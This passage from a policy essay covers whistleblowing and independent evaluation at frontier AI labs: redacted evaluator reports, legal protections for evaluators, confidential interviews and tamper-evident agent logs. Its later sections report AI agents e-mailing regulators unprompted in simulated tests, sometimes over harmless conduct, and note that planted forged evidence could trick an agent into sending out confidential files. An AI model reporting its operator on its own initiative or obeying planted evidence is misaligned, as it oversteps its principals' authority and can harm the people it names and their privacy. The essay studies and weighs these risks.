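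METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public got mostly the conclusion. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to say whether redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often allowed several interpretations.

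A third review shows the limits of working from documents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The three METR researchers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

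Anthropic had written down all of this information and chosen to hand it over. If the engineer's manager had also put the false result into the internal report, a reviewer who read only that report would have repeated it. Someone who spent eleven weeks inside the company could compare the report with the original log, but would need a reason to look at that one test out of hundreds.

### An evaluator's legal position

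An evaluator who did find the log would have less protection than the engineer. The amendments made shortly before SB 53 passed restricted its whistleblower protections to employees, which excluded evaluators too. LawAI points out that evaluators have no protection from retaliation even for taking part in a government investigation.

For an evaluator, retaliation would usually mean losing access rather than being dismissed. The company could end the pilot, decline the next request for access or object to a particular person. OpenAI, for example, must approve the Transluce staff who work there and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If OpenAI used that power to exclude someone who had reported it to the state, she might keep her job at Transluce but lose any chance of seeing OpenAI's records again. California's general whistleblower statute bars employers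 from punishing their own staff, so it would probably not help her against OpenAI.

Older federal rules are more useful to an outside evaluator because they are not limited to employees. The SEC's ban on impeding reports and the immunity for giving trade secrets to an official in confidence both protect any individual. If she suspected that the false result broke SB 53's ban on misleading statements, she could send the log to California's Attorney General without liability under trade secret law. The company might still sue her organisation for breach of contract.

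The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers people whom a company pays for their work, and good evaluators often refuse payment. METR took none from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and Transluce accepts only computing power, equipment and workspace from OpenAI. They do this to stay independent, but it would probably leave them without the bill's protection. Congress could fix this by covering anyone with access to a company's systems under an agreement with it. The EU Whistleblower Directive comes closer to that, but normally only for evaluators whose working relationship falls under EU law.

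Evaluators would be harder to punish if companies had to have them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that Congress require outside testing and put evaluators inside the leading labs. Illinois has already gone part of the way with SB 315, which will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. This is the first such state requirement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Companies will not be able to drop these audits as they can a voluntary pilot. But they could still favor auditors who ask fewer questions, and a yearly audit might come eleven months after a dangerous release.

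### Interviewing every insider

An employee takes a bigger risk by approaching an evaluator than by answering an evaluator's questions. Evaluators can therefore interview everyone with access to a project, in private, whether or not anyone has complained. If all five insiders are interviewed, the manager learns nothing from seeing that the engineer was.

Interviews may also bring out people who would never have volunteered. An insider can easily put off writing to a regulator, but if an evaluator asks her directly whether the published result matches the log, she has to tell the truth, lie or visibly avoid the question. Suppose each of the five has a 5% chance of reporting unprompted and a 20% chance of speaking up when asked. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks up rises from 23% to 67%. These percentages are invented, but asking insiders directly plausibly makes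 a large difference.

Current arrangements fall well short of this. METR interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic, a tiny share of the staff. That was reasonable for measuring the pace of research, but if something embarrassing came out, those fifteen would be the obvious suspects. OpenAI's pilot with Apollo is more restrictive. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who is not on the list would therefore reveal herself to OpenAI by trying to report something. Evaluators can ask to speak to more people, but OpenAI would know whom they had asked for.

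Homewood and colleagues explain why even people whom reviewers interview may hold back. They may fear retaliation from managers or peers, or doubt that speaking will change anything. They may want to protect their pay, and the paper cites research in which groups behaved dishonestly when they stood to share a reward, as employees with company stock do. Some will worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. The company may also worry that a review showing it knew of a danger and did nothing could help someone prove negligence later. The evidence comes largely from auditing in other industries, though some employees there have told reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management.

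The paper recommends that companies hold interviews "designed to be credibly anonymous", protect whistleblowers and tell staff exactly what their confidentiality agreements allow. With five people, an interview can be confidential but hardly anonymous, because the interviewer knows who they are, so confidentiality depends on what the evaluator does afterwards.

The manager may be able to tell who talked from the order of events. If the evaluator interviews two of the five people on Monday and asks for the missing log on Tuesday, the manager has two suspects instead of five. The evaluator should request every log at the outset, keep the interviews to the same length, and finish them all before following up on what anyone said. These precautions don't protect a source who reports something few people knew. If the manager gave the order to falsify the result in front of only the engineer and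 one colleague, any mention of that order points to the two of them, however many interviews took place.

Terms meant to protect the company can make it easier to trace an employee who talks to an evaluator. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstanding, but if only five people know something, asking the company to confirm it reveals that one of them has talked. Apollo would do better to look for the same fact in the records. However, Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies track which files a reviewer reads, and a sudden interest in one log could be just as revealing.

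An evaluator can hide a real complaint among false ones, using a method related to randomised response in survey research. Suppose each interview ends with a mark for "concern" or "no concern", and a computer changes a quarter of the "no concern" marks to "concern" at random. If each insider has a 20% chance of raising a concern, only half of the recorded concerns will be real, and a manager who obtained the list could not be sure whether any particular person on it had raised one. However, a group of five with nothing to report would still produce at least one mark 76% of the time. The evaluator would have to follow up every mark, without being able to tell from the mark alone which test to examine. That may be practical if following up means rerunning a few automated tests, but not if it means a month of investigation.

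### Would an AI system report its operator?

Evaluators still need somebody or something to tell them where to look. When AI agents run the tests and write up the results, an agent may be the only witness to a falsified figure.

Anthropic drew attention to this possibility in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing the model's safety tests. In one simulated scenario, the model worked as an agent for a fictional drug company, with access to its files and e-mail, and was told to act boldly in line with its values. It found evidence that the company was falsifying clinical trial data and e-mailed the US drug regulator. Anthropic wrote that the model would "frequently" take bold steps like this when it saw serious wrongdoing, had powerful tools and had been told to take initiative. Ordinary users would seldom create these conditions, but Anthropic treated the behavior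 as a risk.

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether agents would report various kinds of staged misconduct to outsiders without the user's knowledge. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. Prompting an agent to act morally raised them substantially, while a more complex task, extra tools or a detailed workflow lowered them. Agents in real companies usually have complex tasks and detailed workflows, so the dramatic scenarios probably overstate how often they would report misconduct.

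Some models also tried to report companies for plainly harmless conduct, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic found this using Petri, a tool it released in October 2025 that uses one AI model to test others. Developers have since replaced the models in all of these tests, and the newer models may behave differently.

Developers now tell their models not to do this. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 says that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be right in principle once other options have failed. But it tells Claude to more or less rule out unauthorised reporting for now, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no system for handling such reports. Claude may object, refuse to take part, or use a reporting channel approved by someone with the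 authority to do so. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, lists whistleblowing among the goals that a model must not pursue on its own initiative.

Under rules like these, if the manager told a model to record a failed test as a pass, the model could refuse. The manager could then enter the pass by hand, and the model would not report it to anyone outside the company.

### Should models be able to report?

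An AI witness is useful because the usual threats don't work on it. A company can't exclude it from a share sale or cancel its visa. It can also help protect human insiders. If both the five employees and the project's agents could have sent an anonymous report, the manager can't be sure that one of the five sent it, at least until someone checks the agents' logs.

False alarms are a strong objection to letting AI systems report to the authorities. Anthropic's internal platform handled more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. If a model wrongly reported only one decision in a million, the authorities would receive about 1,000 false reports a month from one company. A human review team could filter them out, but it would probably work for the company.

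A false report by a model can also harm the people it names, and the model may lack context that a human colleague would have, such as that a suspicious file belonged to a training exercise. An outsider could exploit this to steal confidential files by planting forged evidence of a crime and a fake regulator's address for the model to send them to. Reporting by models also threatens privacy. Employees and customers share medical details, legal advice and half-formed ideas with these systems, and many would stop if a misreading could get them reported to the police.

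Having many AI agents as potential witnesses gives less safety than it seems to, because copies of one model share the same training. If that training stops one copy from reporting, it will probably stop the rest, so for this purpose 30,000 copies are closer to a single witness than to 30,000. The formula for independent choices, which makes at least one report look almost certain when there are thousands of witnesses, therefore overstates the chance of a report.

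The people with most reason to fear an AI witness also control it. They could train it to stay silent or, as in the coup scenario, to serve them secretly. Simpler measures would also work, such as removing its e-mail access, splitting the work so that no agent saw both the log and the published result, or giving the job to a more compliant model. An AI witness is therefore more useful against a middle manager who cannot change the model than against the chief executive.

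An authorised channel would avoid some of these problems. A company could let its AI agents send concerns to independent directors or an embedded evaluator, who would check them before anyone contacted a regulator. Anthropic's constitution already allows Claude to use such a channel. However, a company with something to hide is unlikely to set one up unless the law requires it.

### Records instead of witnesses

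SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect an "employee", and the Directive protects people who learn of a breach through work, so none of them covers an AI model. Their remedies also assume a person, since a model has no wages or job to recover. The closest equivalent to retaliation would be deleting the model or retraining it not to report, and these laws forbid neither. A regulator may act on information from a model even though the model has no legal right to provide it.

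The law could do more by protecting the records that AI agents leave. A manager can ask an employee in person to falsify a result, but normally has to type the same instruction to an agent. The system can store that instruction along with the agent's reasoning, the files it opened and the result it wrote. Even if automation removes four of five human witnesses, these records may be better evidence than those witnesses could have given.

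Such records help only if they are kept. US federal law already makes it a crime to destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun. But prosecutors would have to prove that intent, and a company that routinely deletes its agents' logs after thirty days has an innocent explanation. A legal duty to keep safety-test logs for several years would remove that explanation.

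The company could also alter a log while appearing to keep it. To make edits detectable, it could compute a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed them, and give the code to a regulator or evaluator. The code reveals nothing about the logs' contents, so sharing it puts no trade secrets at risk. But it cannot prove that the logs were complete to begin with, since a manager could run an embarrassing test on a machine that kept no record.

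Somebody also has to read the logs, and an evaluator could do this by choosing a random sample and using an AI model from a different developer to search it for instructions to change results. Transluce's pilot, which includes a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs, shows that at least one company will let outsiders read this kind of material. Random checks are especially useful for a small group because the evaluator can find the false result without any of the five speaking up, so the manager has no reason to look for a source.
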